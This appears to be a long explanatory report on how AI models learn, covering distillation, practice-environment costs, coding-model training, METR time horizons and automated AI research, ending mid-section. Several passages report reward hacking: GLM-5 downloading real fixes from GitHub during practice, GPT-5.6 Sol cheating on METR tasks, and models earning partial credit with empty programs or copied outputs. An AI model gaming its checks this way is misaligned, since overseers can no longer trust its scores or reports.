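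Letting the student make its own attempts explains only a small part of Liang and colleagues' result. Plain on-policy distillation recovered 30.0% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 24.2% for training on the specialists' answers. The rest of the result came from starting with an average of all the models' weights, choosing questions that a specialist could answer and the student couldn't, and giving each specialist equal influence. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on teachers' answers did as well as the on-policy method. Liang and colleagues think such results come from specialists that are easy to combine because they have changed little from the starting model.

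### What the short lag of open models shows

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, follow the best closed models quite closely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was as good at release as the best closed model publicly available 64 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but the lag varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cybersecurity skills, and *How far behind are open models* reports four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be longer on private tests because developers prepared their models for the public ones, or because copied skills are narrower than the originals.

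Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the short lag between leading models and their followers shows that data is the main driver of progress. A follower can collect a leading model's answers through its public interface, but not its training tricks. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that five Chinese firms gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

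The lag is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because followers have other ways to catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled chips, purchased practice environments, espionage, returning researchers, and China's own talent and data. Saif Khan, a policy researcher in Washington, estimates that the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which would still leave the followers within about a year of the leaders.

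Anthropic says its new defences have cut the harvesting of its models' answers by 90 to 99%. The United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months, but it will be hard to tell how much of any increase comes from reduced distillation rather than the chip restrictions.

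A short lag also doesn't show that followers could take the lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that distillation can keep closing the gap but makes it hard to get ahead.

### The order of lessons

A curriculum is a planned order of lessons, usually from easy to hard. Order makes no difference to Goldman and Kearns's ideal learner, which eliminates every rule that conflicts with an example. Order can matter for people and neural networks, which change gradually. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Japanese speakers learned to distinguish English "r" and "l" better when they heard exaggerated versions first.

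In reinforcement learning, the order of tasks determines whether the model learns anything from its attempts, because a group of attempts with identical scores produces no update. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build practice environments, in a project with Epoch AI. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain a success, compared with 28% of groups of 16. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the tasks at 0% become learnable as the model improves. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%, while Khatri and colleagues dropped tasks at 90%.

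Another interviewee said that tasks also need to share skills. A model that practises spreadsheet formulas and then simple budgets may become able to attempt a company's accounts, whereas practice on unrelated puzzles probably wouldn't help. Teaching related tasks in order of difficulty can change what a model is able to learn as well as how fast it learns. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language, the model learned shortcuts from easier problems, which let it solve problems it had never solved before.

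Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and practice in which a model trains on material from the field it will work in, such as code, medical records or worked solutions. It makes practice more productive by raising the pass rate beforehand. If the pass rate on a set of tasks rises from 0.1% to 2%, the share of 16-attempt groups that contain a success rises from 1.6% to 28%, so the same amount of practice produces about 17 times as many useful groups. On-policy distillation benefits in a similar way, because the student receives no grade for good tokens it doesn't write.

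Mid-training can also damage earlier skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on its internal documents. The assistant's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary conversations made up 30% of the training material, the scores were 36% and 79%. The lab then used on-policy distillation, with the original assistant as the teacher, which brought the scores to 41% and 83%. Developers can thus use an old version of a model to restore most of the skill a newer version has lost, without repeating the original training.

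### Experts, tasks and prices

Teacher models can only pass on skills that some model already has, so developers still depend heavily on people for new ones. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes doctors, lawyers and finance professionals who design tasks and write example answers and grading criteria (rubrics). Software engineers build the settings the model works in, such as a copy of a shopping site or an office program.

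Dwarkesh Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, but developers can spread the cost over an enormous number of uses. If 300 experts each worked 500 hours at $100 an hour, they would cost $15 million, or 1.5 cents per use over a billion uses.

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the workplace messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. Hundreds of tasks can use the same copy. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

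DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks to train one of its 2025 models, according to Kourabi and Dylan Patel. The tasks would have cost $5 million to $49 million at the interviewees' prices, but DeepSeek extracted them from public code. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in a year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks.

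Besides money, quality control limits the supply of tasks. Interviewees said finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Contractors may have a language model do the work they are paid for, and many copied websites have too many bugs to be useful. Builders also have to revise a task many times before models stop finding ways to cheat. One founder said the company's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks of the required quality.

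### How much to spend on one task

Developers have more reason to buy expensive tasks when a bad task would waste a lot of computation. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should spend about as much on a task as on the computation a model uses to practise it. They work at Mechanize, which sells practice environments, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) agrees in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that good environments justify a lot of spending, but thinks their estimate could be ten or more times too high for an average task.

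The computation for one task costs

tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per run × number of runs

The first column below uses Mechanize's assumptions, which reflect its expectation that attempts would get longer within a year. The second uses the attempt length Mechanize reported for August 2025 and divides the price by three, because Greenblatt thinks public prices may be three times developers' costs.

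| | Mechanize's assumptions | Lower assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $15 | $5 |
| Attempts per run | 64 | 64 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 5 |
| Computation per task | $2,400 | $160 |

If a flaw in the task wastes half the computation, fixing it is worth up to $1,200 under the first set of assumptions and $80 under the second. Mechanize is right that longer attempts make good tasks more valuable, but whether developers should spend as much on tasks as on computation depends on how much each extra dollar improves the task. Greenblatt expected them to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computation, partly because it is hard to hire and organise people quickly.

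The prices that Barber and Denain report are closer to Mechanize's figure, but they are for tasks that people build for sale. Developers also use many tasks that software generates automatically, so the average cost per task is probably much lower.

### Lessons written by models

Models already do much of the work of turning public code into practice tasks. Kourabi and Dylan Patel describe the SWE-rebench project, which began with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software. A language model worked out how to install each program, and automated checks then tested whether at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and all the failing tests passed after it. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

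Another project, SWE-smith, has a model put bugs into working programs and keeps each bug that makes an existing test fail. The model doesn't need to be able to find and fix the bug, because the original program is already a correct answer. A model can therefore write tasks too hard for it to solve. The method works wherever creating a problem is easier than solving it, but it can't supply a good legal argument or a sound diagnosis. Invented bugs may also differ from the mistakes programmers make.

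Models can write rubrics too, but people still wrote most of them in January 2026, according to Kourabi and Dylan Patel. A model that misunderstands a subject will write a rubric with the same misunderstanding, and a student model that practises with that rubric will learn the error. Checking the rubric against reliable documents helps with facts but less with judgement. Machine-made tests, such as those in the CodeScaler experiments, have a similar weakness.

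Training a model on its own unselected answers can harm it, even though those answers contain nothing new to it. Thinking Machines Lab had a 32-billion-parameter model answer a large set of ordinary requests, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Its ability to follow instructions declined at every practical step size. The lab attributes this to each batch differing slightly, by chance, from the model's average behaviour. The first update therefore changes the model a little, so the remaining answers no longer match its current behaviour, and the errors build up. On-policy distillation from a fixed teacher avoids this because the student keeps writing new attempts and the teacher's grades pull it back towards the same target.

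In September 2025, Greenblatt doubted that models would soon build good environments mostly by themselves. Engineers need perhaps a few days to build a new type of environment, and Greenblatt guessed that it would be about three years before models could reliably do work of that length. That forecast came before the large improvements of 2026, such as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and is probably too slow. Greenblatt also expected models to help people build environments at first, then gradually take over more of the work. As they do, people will probably spend less time writing tasks and more time checking whether a high score means that the model did what they wanted.

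## Programming as a test case

Programming has had almost every advantage described so far, yet machines still needed far more experience than a person to learn it. A single training run lasts weeks or months, but researchers took about five years to go from models that could write a short function to models that can finish a week's work.

### Training a coding model

Two reports from early 2026 describe the process from pretraining to practice. *GLM-5* (2026) comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) comes from Alibaba. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train and run them. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Coder-Next uses 3 billion of its 80 billion.

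GLM-5 was first trained on 27 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on about 1.5 trillion tokens of longer documents in mid-training. Mid-training included about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests. An issue is a bug report or feature request, and a pull request is the change a programmer proposes in response. With the relevant files from each project, the pairs came to about 160 billion distinct tokens.

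Alibaba's team collected code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens of it came as whole projects, which helped more than separate files did. The team made exercises from finished changes by undoing each change and giving the model files from the project, some of them irrelevant, so the model had to learn where to make a change as well as what to write.

Both teams then fine-tuned their models on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Zhipu's team left mistakes in these records but excluded the mistaken steps from the loss, so the model could learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

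For reinforcement learning, Zhipu's team built over 10,000 practice environments from real issues in nine programming languages. Its software could run more than 1,000 attempts at once. The team discarded attempts that failed only because the sandbox crashed, so that training wouldn't penalize good work. Alibaba's team made about 800,000 checkable tasks by inserting bugs into working projects. As the model practised on software projects, its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

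The model also learned to cheat. Its practice projects came from GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's public code, and it would reconnect a project to the site and download the real fix. The team stopped this by blocking any command that combined a link to a project with a tool for downloading it.

Finally, Alibaba's team distilled four specialist models into one, while Zhipu's team used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to restore skills that later training had weakened. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bug reports, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed about 71%. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of late 2025, fixed 78 to 79% in Alibaba's tests.

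### The cost in examples, computation, time and money

People can usually get a first programming job after a six-month full-time course of about 1,000 hours, or a four-year degree of perhaps 5,600. If they spent all those hours reading at 500 tokens a minute, they would read 30 million to 168 million tokens. The issues and pull requests in GLM-5's training data alone contain roughly 1,000 to 5,000 times as much text. Students have also been exposed to language since childhood, but even if we add Patel's 200 million tokens for that, GLM-5 was trained on at least 77,000 times as much text in total.

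GLM-5's pretraining and mid-training took an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is more than 20 times as many as GPT-3's training took. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would need about 540 years, and 10,000 chips would need 20 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the computation would cost about $9.5 million.

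These estimates leave out practice, failed experiments and salaries. They also leave out teacher models, which can be expensive. Alibaba's team had a 480-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages as clean documents and produce many of the example attempts, so Qwen3-Coder-Next depended on computation already spent on the larger model. On the other hand, most of GLM-5's training text was not about programming, and the same run taught it mathematics, science and several human languages.

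The specialist stages can be fairly quick. Qwen3-Coder-Next's training text runs to 30 September 2025, and the report appeared in March 2026, so the team finished the remaining training in about five months at most. The six-month course takes about as long, but the student would be learning one or two programming languages, and Qwen3-Coder-Next was already a capable general model when its specialist training began.

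### From short functions to a week's work

HumanEval is a set of 164 short functions, described in words, for a model to write. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that OpenAI's Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on public code, wrote 28.8% of them correctly on the first attempt, while GPT-3 wrote none. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) found that OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, scored 97% on 154 of the same problems. HumanEval could no longer distinguish good models from better ones, and it had never measured whether a model could navigate a large program.

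SWE-bench, released in October 2023, tests whether a model can fix bugs in real projects. The best model at the time fixed about 2% of the bugs in the full set. The later scores of 70 to 80% are for the Verified subset, which people had checked for unfair tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A fix counts if the project's tests pass. However, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

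METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. People do each task while METR records how long they take, and each model attempts it about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It does not measure how long the model takes.

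The estimates below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
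| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | Faster, Please! |
| GPT-6 Astra | reported November 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, which is just over nine doublings in 44 months, or about one every five months. The pace has increased. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

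Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few to show where it would fail. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. The November update added longer tasks.

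A 50% success rate is also a low standard for anyone who wants to delegate work to a model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. This makes β equal to 1 in the formula above, so the model would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks that take a person ten minutes or less.

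METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that software can score every task, that none requires working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. The human completion times come from a small group of METR's acquaintances, who may not be typical programmers.

Naam compares the benchmark with data OpenAI and Google have published about their employees' use of AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on internal tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's correction for unclear requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimates that the equivalent benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

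Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are for skilled programmers who don't know the project, and a specialist who does might be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the gaps to a factor of three or four. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured directly. Still, real tasks seem harder for models than benchmark tasks of the same length, as one would expect if part of the difficulty is working out what somebody wants.

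Another measure is the share of a company's code that AI writes. This share is weak evidence of how good the code is or who decided what to build, and it can be high even if programmers write as much code by hand as before.

If a company's output of code grew 45-fold and AI wrote 90% of it, the programmers would still be writing 4.5 times as much code as the company produced before. The handwritten part would fall below the earlier total only if AI's share passed 97.8%. Growth in output is also a poor measure of productivity, because a long program may do no more than a well-organised short one.

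### Why programming came early

The usual explanation for models' fast progress in programming is that public code is plentiful, code is easy to check, and AI developers are experts in the subject. These developers can tell when a model's program is bad, build practice environments themselves, and use the resulting models every day. Different kinds of programming lack different advantages, so comparing models' progress across them gives a rough test of the explanation.

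Source code rebuilt from a commercial game can be checked reliably, even though studios rarely release the original. A finished game contains only the machine instructions that a compiler produced. Hobbyists write new source code, compile it and compare the result with those instructions. If the two match, the new code does the same thing as the original, and any differences show where to look for mistakes. A model could practise this without seeing the original source code, because the comparison would score each attempt.

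In principle, a good enough check can replace examples of the exact answer, although the model would still need to know the programming language. A program can produce the expected output and still be hard to read, because comparing outputs can't test whether the names and comments make sense.

AI developers understand research well, but no program can quickly check whether a study was worth doing. METR's November update included tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

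Models kept improving rapidly on tasks that software can check. Newsroom America attributes the gains in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Developers' expertise is therefore not enough by itself, and checks that are easy to run seem to matter more. But the comparison isn't perfectly fair, since METR's staff may have held the designs to a higher standard than passing a test.

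Programs in rare languages are easy to check, but little public code is written in those languages. The largest public collection of code holds about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes each of Julia and Fortran, according to *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025). Giagnorio and colleagues translated the same problems into nine languages and tested four models from 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 79% in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages such as Lua and R, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models had been trained on almost no code in either. On the hardest problems, no model scored above about 1% in the two new languages.

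The amount of public code doesn't fully explain how well the models do in a language. They generally did better in Lua than in R, even though R has nearly twice as many public projects, perhaps because Lua is more like Python. Most failures in the new languages were syntax errors, so the models could often work out how to solve a problem but not write the solution in valid code.

### Does a model need a hundred teachers for a new language?

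Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI models need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, even after pretraining, while an educated person doesn't. A reader replied that models look much more efficient than people when judged by how well they learn a language from material in the prompt. Experiments on rare and new programming languages give some support to each view, depending on the model and whether it can run its programs.

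The most direct test is to put a language's documentation in the prompt and ask for a program. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) did this with deliberately difficult languages. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them. Befunge-98 programs run around a two-dimensional grid, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. The 80 problems are ordinary exercises. The best models solved all of them in Python, but at most a few of the easiest in the difficult languages. Adding three example programs raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

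In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let each agent save files, run programs any number of times and carry its work from one problem to the next. Each agent could submit up to three answers per problem to hidden tests. With this setup, GPT-5.4's results changed completely.

| Language | Documentation only | Up to five tries with error messages | Full workspace |
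|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 worked out how to use each language by experimenting, much as a programmer would, with no change to its weights and no solved problems in its workspace. The languages weren't entirely new to it, since GitHub lists about 2,000 Brainfuck projects, but it clearly couldn't use them from memory.

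The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a much longer Brainfuck program, which passed. Python let it name memory cells and reuse pieces that worked. When the researchers forbade this method, Opus solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The agents had learned what the commands do, but not how to write long programs in them by hand.

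GPT-5.4, Opus and Kimi K2.5 all scored between 76% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages across the four languages were 99.7%, 86.9% and 11.3%. Written advice on the successful strategy barely helped weaker agents. A small library of working Python tools from one stronger agent, with no solved problems in it, helped some of them much more. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't combine the tools and went only from 4 to 7.

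The other way to teach a model a language is to change its weights. Giagnorio and colleagues collected the official documentation and nearly all the recent public code they could find for Gleam and MoonBit, a total of 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. The table compares methods on the hardest problems. The same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, scored 71% on these problems in Python.

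| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder with no help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar programs in the prompt (GPT-4o for Gleam, o3-mini for MoonBit) | 1.2% | 12% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on functions with written descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen with further pretraining on all the code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with instruction-following restored | 26.1% | 32.6% |

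Further pretraining worked better than fine-tuning, probably because it could use whole files and manuals instead of only the functions that had descriptions. The last row uses a trick. The team trained the base version of the model, which doesn't reliably follow instructions. It then subtracted the original base weights from those of the ordinary instruction-following version, and added the difference to the newly trained weights:

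new model = trained base + (instruction-following version − original base)

This takes almost no computation, and it doubled the Gleam score on these problems. The training also took little computation, since five passes through the Gleam text need at most about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 19 hours on one chip at the speed assumed for GLM-5.

The amount of material supports Patel. At 500 tokens a minute, a person would need about 940 hours to read the Gleam text once, but only about 100,000 tokens of it are documentation, which would take less than four hours. A programmer who had read the documentation and practised for a few weeks would expect to solve more than a quarter of these problems. The models in this experiment are old, though, and they wrote each program without running it, which made the task much harder.

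A smaller model can also beat larger ones by training on a rare language. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating long formulas. On one set of 100 tasks, no model, including one with 756 billion parameters, wrote any well-formed programs without documentation. After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model did clearly better on some groups of tasks than much larger models that had the documentation in their prompts. On other groups, the samples were too small to show which did better.

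Practice reduces the need for examples in a new programming language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues took 5,369 competition problems and checked only what each program printed, so the same problems and tests worked for any language. Adding a language took a short file with instructions for installing it and running a program, plus some advice on common mistakes. For OCaml and Fortran, another model wrote that advice after reading faulty programs, and set-up took an hour per language. Training used 32 attempts per problem and tested up to 150,000 programs per run. A 4-billion-parameter model became about as good at five uncommon languages as open models with 16 billion to 70 billion parameters.

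The model could start learning from practice even when only 0.09% of its attempts succeeded. If that rate were the same for every problem, about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a success, and one pass through the problems would give the model about 150 such groups to learn from. The team also tried giving partial credit, but models learned to earn it by submitting empty programs or copying the expected outputs of the public tests.

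A model might even write its own exercises. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model read the raw manual for Lua, wrote tasks and trained on answers confirmed by an interpreter, a program that runs code directly. Its scores improved, but the researchers regraded similar questions neutrally and found that most of the gain came from the model adapting to the test procedure. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model learned much Lua.

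Patel's claim is roughly right about the amount of practice that smaller models need, but wrong about the strongest models on short problems. GPT-5.4 needed no teacher, only a way to run its programs. Even the small models in *Agnostics* needed only an hour of somebody's time, rather than a hundred experts in each language, along with a large set of problems that people had already written for other purposes and far more attempts than any student would make. It is harder to say whether a model can learn to write large, well-organised programs in a new language this way, because tests of short exercises don't measure that skill and good organisation is hard to check. A developer would be most likely to need Patel's professors to teach that skill.

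## From rates of learning to the growth of AI capabilities

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If machines can learn this work as they learned to program, they can work on the methods by which machines learn, and each improvement may help them find the next. Some researchers expect this loop to cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen within months. Their argument has four premises.

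1. Parallel practice with automatic feedback gives machines far more learning in a day than any person gets.
2. Machines can learn enough of AI research in this way to automate it.
3. Automated researchers could then make learning itself much more efficient.
4. Machines could then learn most other skills without long contact with the world.

Someone who accepts everything but the last premise would expect machines that are superb AI researchers and poor hospital managers.

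### Centuries of practice in a day

Machines already work in parallel on a large scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were active at any given moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At that rate, they would work 720,000 hours a day, as many as a person with a full-time job of 2,000 hours a year would work in 360 years.

Not every hour of work leads to learning, though. An agent's work improves the next model only if a training update uses it, scores carry little information, and very large batches waste experience. Machines can still learn far faster than people despite this waste. Even the 80 useful years a day left to Steinhardt's million copies would be about 29,000 times a person's rate.

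Slow feedback is a bigger problem than waste, but AI researchers can often get feedback fairly quickly. They can try many ideas on small models in minutes or hours. However, an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a full training run takes weeks.

### How much of AI research machines do

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no person in the loop. Anthropic had its own models rate internal records of its work, such as Slack messages. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person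 supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of it.

The estimate depends on Claude models judging how much Claude did, from records that people kept for other purposes. It also measures a share of work rather than a share of progress. If the work that Claude led took no staff time, staff would have 74% of the work left and could finish the same projects 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

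Controlled tests give better evidence that machines can learn the skills involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

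Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

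One objection is that choosing the question is the hard part, and that practice with automatic feedback may never teach good judgement because nobody can score that choice quickly. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 was rated better than the researcher in 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview in 64%. This shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers, because the test only included cases where the researcher had chosen badly.

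Anthropic also replies that AI progress rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Most of it comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models are good at that. Even if people still chose every direction, each could direct far more work. This reply supports a large speed-up but not full automation. If setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time and machines do everything else instantly, people can work at most 20 times as fast, and less if they also have to check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

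### Faster researchers and faster progress

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an 11-week investigation of how much all this help speeds up progress. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

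The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

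An acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. That change in how models learn had an effect as large as the one METR measured, even though AI systems did little of the research at the time.

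In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much greater effect, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR gave these answers very little weight. Progress also speeds up less than researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments and share a limited number of chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast to double the pace of progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, they would have to work about 8 times as fast.

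### Forethought's model of automated research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled what would happen after AI systems took over all the research at one company. They held the number of chips constant, so all progress came from software. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more computation, including algorithms, data and training methods. Software counts as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software had recently been doubling every three months and accounted for half of AI progress.

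At the start, 30 AI systems replace each researcher. Each is as capable as the person and thinks 30 times as fast, so the amount of labour rises 900-fold, but software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 systems work in parallel multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they also duplicate some of each other's work. Other methods gave estimates from 5 to 28 for roughly this level of ability, and the paper uses a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8.

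The same rule fits METR's numbers surprisingly well. If Anthropic's staff worked 12 times as fast, software progress would be 12^0.5, or about 3.5, times as fast. Computation would still supply the other half of progress at its usual rate, so overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. Researchers could therefore speed up a lot while progress speeds up only modestly, though this doesn't confirm the polls.

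What happens next depends on the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software also doubles the effective number of automated researchers, which makes the next doubling 2^p times as fast. The number *p* measures the returns to parallel labour. At the paper's median of 0.3, twice as many researchers speed up progress by only 23%. Meanwhile the easiest improvements have gone, and this makes the next doubling 2^(p/r) times as slow. Combining the two gives

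next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p/r − p)

If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, it slows down.

The model also sets a limit on how much software can improve, because no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, until *r* reaches zero at the limit.

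### One run of doublings

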